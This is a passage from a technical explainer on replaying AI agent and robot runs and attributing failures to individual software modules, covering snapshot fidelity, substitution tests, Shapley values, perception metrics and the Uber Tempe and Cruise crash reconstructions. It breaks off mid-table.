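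| Comparison | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot and live run | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot with stream position, and live run | 0 | 0 |

The five copies agreed because they all had the same seed and started at the beginning of the random number stream. Suppose a call fails whenever the next number is below 0.20, and the stream begins 0.62, 0.81, 0.35, 0.11. The live run has made three calls before the snapshot, so its next call draws 0.11 and fails. Each restored copy draws 0.62 instead, so its next call succeeds. Comparing the copies with one another can't reveal this error because all five share it.

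In a separate experiment without seeds, copies restored from one snapshot disagreed with one another in 17 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher. Setting a seed made the copies agree but did not make them faithful to the live run. An engineer who sets a seed to make a flaky replay consistent may therefore hide a sign that the replay does not reproduce the live run.

The final score was the same in all these comparisons because the script retried each failed call until it succeeded. An auditor who compared only scores would have concluded that the replay was perfect. Similarly, two warehouse runs could end with the parcel on the right shelf even though the robot nearly hit someone in one of them.

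### Exact replay and agreement in distribution

An exact replay reproduces the original run bit for bit. Agreement in distribution is a weaker standard: individual runs may differ, but repeated runs must produce the same outcomes at the same rates.

The standard an investigator needs depends on the claim. A claim that the email agent would not have written to the press address on 6 March if one file had been worded differently is about a single run. It requires an exact replay of the original and the same random numbers in the altered run, because otherwise the agent might have chosen another recipient by chance. If the claim is that the wording makes a wrong recipient more likely, agreement in distribution is enough, but the investigator has to run both versions many times. With 100 runs of each and a wrong recipient in about 30% of them, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points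 could easily be chance.

Exact replay may be impossible when a provider hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three recorded requests to a hosted model, byte for byte and with the same seed. None of the four calls they could compare reproduced the original reply, whereas all 34 calls on a server they controlled did. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the evidence on batch size. Investigators of hosted agents will often have to settle for claims about how often an outcome occurs.

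Replay rates are difficult to check against an incident that happened only once. If unchanged replays send the email to the press address in 3 of 100 runs, the original may have been a rare event, or the replay may lack something that made the mistake likely. One original run is not enough to tell which. Engineers can check the replay method on a test system by letting the system continue many times from a live state and many times from a restored copy, then comparing the rates.

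### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should publish a replay certificate. The certificate reports the replay's fidelity to a reference run, measured with a fixed way of choosing actions and compared with a required rate set in advance. The reference must be either the live run or a run that repeats every recorded step from the beginning, so that it does not share the snapshot's errors. For claims about rates, the certificate instead shows that restored and live runs agree on a named measure to within a margin set in advance.

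They also want evidence that the comparison can detect a difference. In their experiment, they changed a single field in a saved state 45 times, and the hash detected every change. This check cannot reveal a field missing from the snapshot, such as the position of the random stream.

The certificate would catch some errors that are otherwise easy to miss. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored AppWorld's database files, AppWorld ignored them and kept using copies in memory. No error message appeared, and only a comparison of the restored data exposed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method that reports a measured certificate. Causal Agent Replay, a tool for testing which step changed an agent's outcome, mentions such a measurement but gives no figure.

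The evidence for the proposal is limited. It comes from a workshop position paper whose snapshot experiment used one benchmark, the authors' own snapshot software and no language model. They did not measure whether a different pattern of tool failures would change what a model does next. The perfect result covers only 24 states, which were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

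A certificate also applies only to the continuation that someone tested. Liu and Lu took the run that had passed all their checks under both methods and added the same request for a password reset code to both versions. The versions returned the same reply but stored different codes, because their random streams were at different positions. Either code would have worked, so the difference was harmless here. But an investigator who plans to change how an agent handles passwords should test the replay on steps that use passwords, not only on steps that read files.

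### When the change alters what the robot would have sensed

In an open-loop test, the recorded box keeps getting closer even after the altered robot would have stopped, which can distort the planner's later decisions. If the planner had the box's true position from 3 metres away onward, the robot would stop after 1.2 seconds, 1.6 metres from the box. At that moment in the recording, the original robot is only 0.6 metres from the box and still moving at 1.8 metres per second. A planner that receives this recorded image may order an emergency swerve that the stopped robot would not need.

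The recording can also hide errors. An open-loop test starts each step from the recorded path, so if a planner steers 2 centimetres too far left at every step, the error never grows. On a real floor, the robot would be 20 centimetres off course after ten steps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one of four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Another is that open-loop scores often penalize a safe manoeuvre that differs from the recorded driver's. Some tests simulate the car's movement but do not let the driving system respond to the result. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, takes one plan from the system and follows it for four seconds without letting the system revise it.

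For an altered software agent's calls that have no recorded reply, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule.

For a robot, a closed-loop simulation supplies the missing sensor readings, but they are useful only if the simulated images, vehicle and surroundings are close enough to the real ones. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a compromise in which the simulator generates the test car's views while other road users follow their recorded paths. Their behaviour stays realistic until the test car does something new. If the test car brakes earlier than the original car did, a recorded car behind may hit it, although a human driver would have slowed down.

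Rendering can also cause false failures. In *RECAST* (2026), the same driving planner had different closed-loop outcomes depending on how the simulator drew other vehicles. A recording often shows only one side of a car, so when the simulated camera moves, the far side may be missing or distorted. An investigator could then blame the planner for a rendering error.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes the gap between simulation and reality from variation among repeated simulations. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, move randomly even when runs use the same random seed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarizes a study by Osikowicz and colleagues, which found that about a third of the driving scenarios run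 in CARLA might give inconsistent results. An investigator therefore needs to repeat the same simulation several times, unchanged, before comparing any run with the log.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) measured how simulated images affect a driving system's plans by giving the system original camera frames and simulated versions of the same frames. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. This is encouraging, but the remaining 1% could include the moment before a crash. The comparison also can't cover what the car would see after a changed action takes it off its recorded path, because no original images exist for those views.

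Engineers can also compare whole drives. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a small number of real drives with many simulated ones to estimate average performance in the real world. With n real drives that each have a simulated counterpart, k further simulations and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of their estimate is

(1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)) × the variance from real drives alone.

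If ρ is 0.9 and k is much larger than n, the variance falls to about 19% of its original value, so the engineers need roughly a fifth as many real drives for the same precision. But even a highly correlated simulator can be wrong about individual drives. If every simulated car stopped half a metre too soon, simulated and real stopping distances would correlate perfectly, yet some real collisions would appear as near misses in the simulator.

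Before using a simulator to investigate a single collision, an investigator should check that it reproduces that collision with nothing changed. The warehouse robot starts braking 0.8 metres from the box. If the simulated brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared, it hits the box at 0.89 metres per second. If the log shows an impact at 1.06 metres per second instead, the real deceleration was only about 1.8 metres per second squared, perhaps because the floor was dusty.

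With the corrected value, the robot with the faster processor needs 1.21 metres to stop but has only 1.2, so it hits the box after all. The robot that receives the box's true position from 3 metres away still stops with about 1.5 metres to spare. Correcting the simulator's error therefore overturns the finding about the processor but not the one about perception.

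## Measuring how much each software component contributes

Once an unchanged replay agrees with the original run, an engineer can start changing software modules. The most useful change is usually a substitution, which replaces one module's output with a corrected version. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) introduced this as a way to troubleshoot pipelines of learned models. Earlier researchers had replaced components with people to measure how much the components' flaws reduced a system's performance. Nushi and colleagues asked people for narrower corrections that engineers could later build into the software, so that the results would show where to direct development effort.

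### Correcting one output and running the rest

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the unaltered system on a set of test inputs and score its final outputs.
2. For each input, correct the output of one module. The correction can come from a person, from labelled data or from a simulator that knows the true state of the world.
3. Put the correction back into the system and run all the later modules again.
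4. Score the new final outputs and subtract the original score.

The engineer repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other modules and for combinations of modules. For a combination, the engineer must correct the modules in pipeline order, because the first correction changes the second module's input, and the second correction must apply to the output produced from that new input.

Substitution works only if modules have clear boundaries and someone can tell what a correct output would be. A list of detected objects meets both conditions, but the numbers inside a single driving network don't, so they need different methods.

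Ablation measures how much the system relies on what a module does now, whereas substitution measures how much the module's mistakes hurt the system. If an object detector is right about every image, removing it ruins the system, but correcting it changes nothing. If a ranking module picks among candidate answers at random, removing it and taking the first candidate may do no harm, while correcting it could help a great deal. Ablation is therefore better for deciding which module to delete, and substitution for deciding which to improve.

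### The image-captioning study

Nushi and colleagues tested the method on a system that writes captions for photographs. Its visual detector chooses words from a 1,000-word vocabulary to describe the image and gives each one a confidence score. A language model, which never receives the image, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one.

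The researchers ran the system on 1,000 images and paid online workers to rate the captions and correct the modules' output. Workers added words to the detector's list or removed them, removed the language model's implausible or clumsy captions, and chose the best caption from the reranker's top ten. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it at least 4 out of 5.

| Modules corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
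|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best place to improve, but correcting the reranker helped more. One reason is that the reranker chooses the final caption, so no later module can spoil the correction. But even a perfect reranker could not fix everything, because for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the top ten.

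The language model's small gain of 1.5 points may understate how much a far better language model would help. Workers only removed bad captions from the top ten and did not write better ones, so the gain measures only the effect of filtering. Any substitution result depends on the correction used.

Correcting each of the three modules alone gave gains that add up to 27.5 points, while correcting all three together gained 29.1. The difference of 1.6 points, or 16 captions in 1,000, is the interaction. This small total doesn't show that the modules work independently, because opposite effects can cancel out. On some images, a better word list helps only if the language model also improves, which makes the joint gain larger than the sum of the single gains. On others, correcting either the detector or the reranker is enough to fix the caption, which makes the joint gain smaller than the sum.

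The full set of corrections cost $1,850, including $900 for the language model's. This is cheap compared with building better versions of three modules to find out which improvement was worthwhile.

### Entanglement

An image captioning system described a photograph of a cake as having a blender on top, though there was no blender in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a fairly low confidence of 0.57, the language model had made an odd sentence from the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call this problem entanglement. Each module's quality depends on the output of earlier ones, so nobody can determine how much each one contributed to the error by examining them separately.

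*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares the captioning system with tax software. Suppose one tax module computes income and another computes deductions from it. If the income is wrong and the deductions follow correctly from the wrong figure, the income module is at fault. We can assign the fault this way because a specification defines the right output for every input, including a wrong one. No specification defines which caption a language model should write when its word list includes a blender that isn't in the image.

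Driving software falls between the two. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving systems, checks the planner against the objects that earlier modules reported, and the controller against the planner's path. A planner that drives into an undetected pedestrian therefore passes the check. This avoids blaming the planner for a perception error, but finding out whether a more cautious planner would have avoided the pedestrian anyway requires a run with a different planner.

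### When a better module makes the result worse

Correcting a module can also make the whole system's output worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses at a keyboard, the original caption described the bear as on top of a computer. After workers removed "computer" from the word list and raised the confidence of the correct words to 1.0, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the correction gave more weight to "glasses", and that the language model added a person because its training data contained few bears in glasses.

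Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error. It also appeared in the averages. Correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only its nouns raised the share to 69.1%, but correcting both nouns and verbs raised it to only 68.0%. These differences amount to 7 and 11 captions in 1,000, so chance may explain them, but individual captions show how correcting the verbs can do harm. Given the right verbs, the language model sometimes produced sentences such as "A woman holding an office".

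A later module may have learned to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes. Suppose a camera system reports every object as 20 centimetres farther away than it is, and engineers tune the planner to stop 20 centimetres early. Correcting only the camera system would make the robot stop too soon. Substituting the corrected system would therefore give perception a negative contribution, even though its output had become more accurate.

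In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a customer-service agent with four language-model modules. One rewrites the customer's request, one plans, one (the router) selects a tool, and one writes the reply. They replaced each module's output with a stronger model's and measured the fall in a failure index based on another model's ratings. Replacing the router's output lowered the index most, by 1.018, compared with 0.817 for the planner, 0.589 for the reply writer and 0.357 for the rewriter.

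They then tried to repair the router by adding five corrected examples to its prompt. On 111 new tasks, this raised the failure index by 0.243 for an agent built on GPT-4o mini and by 0.683 for one built on Qwen3-32B, but made almost no difference for one built on Llama 4 Scout. Adding examples to the rewriter's prompt lowered the index for all three agents, though none of these improvements was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. The difference between the effects of the two repairs was significant for the GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B agents.

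Yoon and Kim's explanation is that later modules had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, but their own results give reason to doubt this. Replacing the router's output with a correct action on the new tasks produced large improvements for both agents they tested this way, which is hard to explain if later modules depend on the router's errors. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a better model had almost no effect. The five examples may just have been a poor repair. The diagnosis also has a problem, because the failure index adds up a rating for each module. Replacing the router's output therefore probably lowers the index partly by removing the router's own bad rating, even if the customer gets the same reply.

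Under either explanation, engineers should run the whole system again after repairing a component. Substitution measures the effect of a perfect output, and an actual repair is rarely perfect.

### When a correction changes nothing

A module may be at fault even if correcting its output has no effect, because a later module can hide the benefit. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner ignored everything more than half a metre away. Giving it the box's true position, starting when the robot was 3 metres away, would not prevent the collision, so perception would look irrelevant until someone fixed the planner.

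Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, recommends recording such a result as unresolved. His example is a program that divides money among ten invented assets in a simulated market. The market switches between good, stagnant and crisis periods that the program cannot observe directly. One module detects the current period, a second generates possible future returns, and a third chooses the investments. He scored the program by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary.

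The detector was poor at recognizing crises, but supplying the true period instead of its guess changed the Sharpe ratio by only 0.041 (95% interval ±0.153). Even when given the true period, the generator reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between good periods and crises. When Alzahrani replaced the generator with a simple method that resampled past returns from the same type of period, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.56 to 0.85. This shows that the generator was a bottleneck, but it doesn't rule out the detector as another, because Alzahrani did not test better detection together with a better generator.

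Improving the generator by its own measure didn't reliably help either. One repair raised the share of the difference that the generator reproduced from 47% to 186%, overshooting the true value, and changed the Sharpe ratio by 0.075 ± 0.174. A module's own score can improve without detectably improving the decisions that depend on it.

### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

Testing one module at a time gives misleading results when modules interact strongly. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks. Correcting either module A or module B alone raises this to 62%, but correcting both raises it to 90%. Testing them separately attributes 2 percentage points to each module, which leaves 26 of the 30 points unexplained.

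The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole gain by averaging what each correction adds over every possible order. A adds 2 points if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, because success then rises from 62% to 90%. Its average is therefore 15, and so is B's.

For n modules, the Shapley value of module i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

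The sum runs over every set S of modules that does not include i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of modules in the set, and v(S) is the success rate after correcting them. The second bracket is therefore what correcting i adds once the modules in S are correct. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those modules come before i. With two modules, both fractions are one half:

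φ_A = ½ × (62 − 60) + ½ × (90 − 62) = 15.

The values always add up to the full gain, which is 30 points here. But very different systems can have equal values, as these three invented examples show.

| How A and B combine | No fix | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fixes needed | 60% | 62% | 62% | 90% | 15 each |
| Fixes independent | 60% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 15 each |
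| Either fix enough | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 15 each |

A company that can afford only one fix would gain 2 points in the first system, 15 in the second and 30 in the third. Anyone who reports Shapley values should therefore also publish the success rate for each combination, or at least the interactions, which are 26, 0 and −30 points in these three systems. In the original calculation, the warehouse collision resembles the third system, so the processor and perception each get half the credit.

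The shares also depend on how the engineer divides the system. If a 30-point gain appears only when modules A and B are both correct, each gets 15. If the engineer instead lists A as two modules, and the gain requires both of them and B to be correct, each of the three gets 10, so A's total rises to 20 although the software is the same.

Interactions are harder to measure than single effects. Calculating the interaction between two modules takes four success rates: with neither fixed, with each one fixed alone, and with both fixed. If each rate has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error is 2 points for the interaction and about 1.4 for a single module's effect. Alzahrani ran into this problem when he tested all eight combinations of corrections to three outputs of his generator. Correcting two of them together clearly helped. He estimated that interactions made up 55%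 of the total gain, but with only six simulated markets, the interval around that estimate included zero.

Each module can be corrected or not, so n modules have 2ⁿ combinations. Nushi and colleagues' captioning system has three modules and therefore eight combinations. Their main results omit the three with exactly two modules corrected, so they aren't enough to calculate Shapley values. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) covers all 16 combinations for an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. Each module runs on either a default model or the model under test, so the Shapley values measure the effect of switching models, and no one has to supply correct outputs.

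*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five agent components, so its values measure the effect of adding or removing a component. On a set of mathematics problems, tool use had a value of 19.4 percentage points and planning had a value of −5.7. The agent with all five components answered 24% of 100 questions correctly, while the best version, with only tool use, reasoning and reflection, answered 43%. Planning also had a negative value on a second benchmark, which required looking up facts, with a 95% interval just below zero. A negative value means that adding the component lowered accuracy on average across the combinations, though it may have raised accuracy in some of them.

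This approach soon becomes impractical. Kästner and colleagues mention that Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, contained 18 learned models. Testing every combination would require running 2¹⁸ = 262,144 versions of the software on many drives each.

Random sampling reduces the work. The engineer corrects the modules one at a time in a random order and records how much each correction adds. Averaging these amounts over many orders gives an estimate of each module's Shapley value. For 18 modules, 100 orders require at most 1,702 different combinations, because every order starts with no corrections and ends with all of them. If the amount a module adds varies between orders with a standard deviation of 10 points, its estimated value has a standard error of about 1 point. The estimate could still miss an interaction that appears in very few orders, and random variation between runs adds error.

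### Looking for faults without correct answers

Substitution needs a correct output for each module, which is often unavailable. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) avoids this requirement by testing consistency. It changes an input in a way that should have little effect, such as adding synthetic fog to a photograph, and checks whether each module's output changes more than it should. For example, a sign classifier should read the same speed limit with and without fog.

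Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. If a module satisfies all its relations for a pair of inputs, it passes. The system passes only if every module does. SETA then calculates a failure contribution score for each module:

failure contribution = system failures in which the module broke a relation / all system failures.

If 100 test pairs fail and the detector broke a relation in 80 of them, its score is 0.8. Two modules can fail on the same pair, so the scores can add up to more than 1. Finally, the method divides each score by their total to obtain shares.

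Chowdhury and D'Souza applied this to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects in camera images and passes certain signs and signals to five specialized classifiers, only two of which ran during the experiment. The detector had the highest figure under all ten reported types of image corruption, including blur, snow and frost. Its figure ranged from 0.07 for one type of noise to 0.50 for changed brightness, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.013 to 0.22 for the main-signal classifier.

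It is unclear what these figures measure. The paper presents them as shares, which should add up to 1 for each type of corruption, but their totals range from 0.10 to 1.05. They can't be the undivided scores either, because every system failure involves at least one failing module, so those scores must add up to at least 1. They may be failure rates across all the test images. The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers.

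Even correct scores would only measure how often a module's inconsistency coincides with a system failure. If fog makes the detector draw a box in the wrong place, the classifier receives the wrong part of the image and may change its answer. SETA then counts both modules, although a correct box might have prevented both errors. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores are correlational.

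SETA records a system failure if any module breaks a relation, even when the final output doesn't suffer. For example, if fog moves a detected box slightly too far but every later result stays the same, SETA still attributes a system failure to the detector. But a classifier that misreads a sign the same way in clear and foggy images passes, because its answers agree.

The results also depend on the choice of relations. The railway detector's relations forbid it from reporting new objects in a corrupted image but allow it to miss objects it found in the original, so a detector that found nothing in fog would satisfy them. When the detector misses a speed sign, the sign classifier does not run. If the test already counts as a failure, the published procedure adds this missing run to the classifier's count, so the classifier is blamed for an object the detector missed.

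SETA is still useful for choosing what to test next, since it runs automatically and needs no labels. An engineer can then give the classifiers the foggy image with the boxes from the clear image, and count how many answers return to normal. This separates the detector's effect from the classifiers' own sensitivity to fog, and also needs no labels.

### Perception accuracy and driving decisions

The usual scores for a perception module are a poor guide to its effect on driving, because they measure only how many objects it finds and how accurately it places them. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) points out that standard scores penalize missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead.

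One solution is to weight each error by its effect on the planned path. The best-known measure of this type is PKL, which Philion and colleagues proposed in 2020. It gives a learned planner the true objects and then the detected ones, and compares the probabilities the planner assigns to the car's future positions. The difference at each future time is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p / q),

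where p is the probability of a position given the true objects, q is its probability given the detected objects, and the sum covers all positions. Suppose that with the true objects the planner gives 80% to stopping and 20% to driving on. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the figures become 10% and 90%, then D = 0.8 × ln(8) + 0.2 × ln(0.22) ≈ 1.36. If it misses a parked car behind the vehicle and the probabilities stay the same, D is zero.

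PKL makes the perception score depend on the planner. If the planner ignores cyclists, the detector isn't penalized for missing them. If the planner chooses badly even when given the true objects, a detection error that happens to improve its choice still counts against the detector. TIP, a later measure, instead models the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected benefit and analyses how perception errors affect that calculation.

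Kaul and colleagues' measures need no planner. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while the object was missing from its list. For a stationary object, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)),

where v is the car's speed, R is the distance and t is the delay before braking. The warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second with a delay of 0.2 seconds. With the box 3 metres away, it needs to brake at only 0.77 metres per second squared. At 1.2 metres, where perception finally reports the box, it needs 2.5, which is more than the 2 its brakes can deliver. For a phantom object, the researchers instead multiply the average unnecessary braking by how long the phantom lasts.

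On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds the researchers chose for a critical error. Ranking systems by their number of errors could also put them in the wrong order. On one dataset, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but its phantoms would have caused about a third less unnecessary braking. On the other dataset, CenterPoint's phantoms would have caused more than twice as much unnecessary braking as AB3DMOT's.

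The calculation behind these measures ignores lanes, so it counts an oncoming car on the other side of the road as a possible collision. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find errors to examine, but say the measures cannot replace closed-loop tests. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes another measure, which separates detection errors that could cause a collision from those that could not.

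Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested directly whether better perception leads to better decisions. They ran the same object detector on camera images at a low and a high resolution, passed each list of objects to the same controller or planner, and scored the two resulting actions against the true scene. The value of the better perception is

V = loss with low resolution − loss with high resolution,

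so a negative value means that the high-resolution images led to a worse decision.

In most frames, the higher resolution made no difference to the decision. In one set of 3,376 frames, it changed the braking score in only 273. Where it did change the score, it made the score worse in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset and planner. In one case, the detector found a bus only at high resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software estimated that it was inside, so the car braked hard for no reason.

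Better perception can reduce total loss even when it worsens many individual decisions. On one dataset, the higher resolution worsened 34% of the affected braking decisions but still removed about half the total loss, because the improvements were larger. On a set of 850 driving scenes, the average benefit was 1.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.3% to 17.4%, so the average effect could be either a benefit or a harm.

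How much perception contributed also depended on which software used its output. In 79 frames, the higher resolution changed the scores of both a braking controller and a learned planner. In 40 of those frames, it helped one and harmed the other. A measurement of perception's contribution therefore applies only to the planner or controller used in the test, and engineers who replace that software need to measure it again.

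All these values concern a single decision, with everything before it fixed. A car that brakes unnecessarily in one frame may recover in the next, or another vehicle may hit it from behind. Pham Cong and Luong compared their single-decision values with 70 simulated continuations lasting 8 seconds. In 57% of cases (interval 41% to 73%), the values and the simulations agreed on whether better perception helped. This level of agreement is consistent with chance.

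## Reconstructing a crash of a robot or self-driving car

After a crash, investigators have a single run to explain and often find several modules whose outputs were wrong. To find out which errors mattered, they can work in this order:

1. Build a timeline of what each module received and produced.
2. Compare each output with what was really there.
3. Find the last moment at which a different output would have avoided the crash.
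4. Run the system again with that different output.

For the warehouse robot, the timeline starts when the box comes into view at 3 metres. The robot needs 1.4 metres to stop after perception reports the box, so at 2 metres per second perception has 0.8 seconds to report it, but it takes 0.9. If the investigator re-runs the collision with the box reported after 0.7 seconds, the robot should stop 20 centimetres short of it. With the faster processor, perception would have 0.95 seconds, which is enough.

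### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, was travelling at about 72 kilometres per hour with one human operator on board. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, built a timeline from the software's records. Investigators found no sensor failures in the records and no mechanical defects in the car, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash. The investigators therefore turned to the software's outputs.

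| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
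| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected the woman early enough, but the software kept predicting the wrong path for her. It predicted paths from an object's earlier positions and from a typical goal for its category, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the software changed an object's category, it discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

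The discarded history is only part of the explanation. The classification stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had some history to use, yet it still predicted that she would continue along the left lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the system's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

That one second matters because it contains the last moment at which the software could have stopped the car in time. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Given these limits and the recorded speeds, the car would have had to start braking a little over 2 seconds before impact to stop short of the woman. This rough estimate ignores processing delays, but it suggests that a correct path prediction would have been enough, even if the software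 had kept classifying her as a bicycle.

The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the woman required harder braking than it was permitted to use. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. The software was also not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, so it planned a gradual slowdown. The operator received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres per hour.

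Removing only the one-second delay would have changed little, because the software would still have slowed the car gradually. Based on the recorded speeds, if the software had also braked as hard as its limits allowed, the impact would have been at 50 to 56 kilometres per hour, because the braking would have built up slowly. Uber later raised the limit on that build-up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With that change as well, the impact speed would have been about 36 kilometres per hour.

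Several causes lay outside the driving software. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the company rarely checked operators' behavior, although it had the means to do so, and that its inadequate safety culture contributed to the operator's prolonged distraction. The NTSB also criticized Arizona for lacking a safety-focused process to approve such tests. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and its brake module could not prioritize between the two systems' commands.

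Uber re-ran the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. The company told the NTSB that the new version correctly classified the woman about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This supports the finding that the crash was avoidable with the same sensors. It does not show which software change mattered, because the new version kept an object's history after reclassification, removed the braking delay and included other changes. The NTSB also does not mention a control run with the March software, and Uber ran the simulation itself while under investigation.

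### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A single event may need two reconstructions. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In a recall notice that November, Cruise attributed the attempt to pull over to its collision-detection software, which had classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic, but it should have stayed where it was.

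An investigator studying the first impact would ask whether the car could have braked sooner, and would have to count the other driver as a cause outside the software. The last chance to prevent the dragging came after the collision. The car would have stayed still if it had classified the impact correctly, so its impact classification needed repair as well as its prediction of pedestrians' paths.

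### Finding causal events by rule

Testing driving software in simulation can produce more crashes than developers have time to study. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, obtained 131 crashes by automatically testing Baidu's Apollo for two days. Their tool analyses recordings with fixed rules, without re-running anything.

ACAV first shortens the recording. It divides it into frames of 0.08 seconds and describes each frame by the road layout, the nearby road users and the planner's current decision. A change in any of these counts as a vote to start a new segment. A change in the planner's decision counts twice, which is enough by itself. The tool then discards segments in which more than 80% of the frames have no junction, crosswalk, stop sign or relevant road user. This removed 62% of the frames before the crash and kept 94% of those that the researchers' safety rules marked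 as critical. In one example, it cut 17 seconds of recording to 4 seconds.

Next, ACAV flags risky frames with rules from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook, such as a rule against overtaking at a junction. For each flagged frame, it compares the car's planned movement with the predicted and actual movements of the other road users. It knows the actual movements because the rest of the recording contains them. The checks run in this order:

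1. If the software had marked the other vehicle as one to ignore, the event is a wrong priority prediction.
2. If the plan avoids the vehicle's predicted path but crosses its actual path, the event is a wrong trajectory prediction.
3. If the prediction was right but the planner made a risky decision, such as overtaking, the event is wrong behavioural planning.
4. If the decision was reasonable but the planned speed led to a collision, the event is wrong motion planning.
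5. If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, the car was out of control, for example because it skidded.

In the Tempe crash, the second check would probably point to trajectory prediction, since the software predicted that the woman would stay in the left lane. But ACAV has no category for perception errors, so it would not identify the repeated reclassification that helped cause the bad prediction.

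Of the 131 crashes, Sun and colleagues excluded 21 in which another vehicle hit the car from behind or the car had already reached its destination. ACAV found causal events in 103 of the remaining 110 and none in the other seven, which were minor scrapes. It reported loss of control in all 103 because every crash took place in rain or snow, so that event was little help in telling the crashes apart. The tool also reported wrong motion planning in 67 crashes and wrong trajectory prediction in 51, often alongside other events.

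A test with planted faults gives better evidence of accuracy. It used eight altered versions of Apollo, each with one fault, such as ignoring every detected vehicle or trying to overtake any vehicle nearby. The test covered 1,206 crashes, and an event counted as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others.

| Faulty module | Crashes | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
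| Prediction | 281 | 100% | 95.97% | 96.44% |
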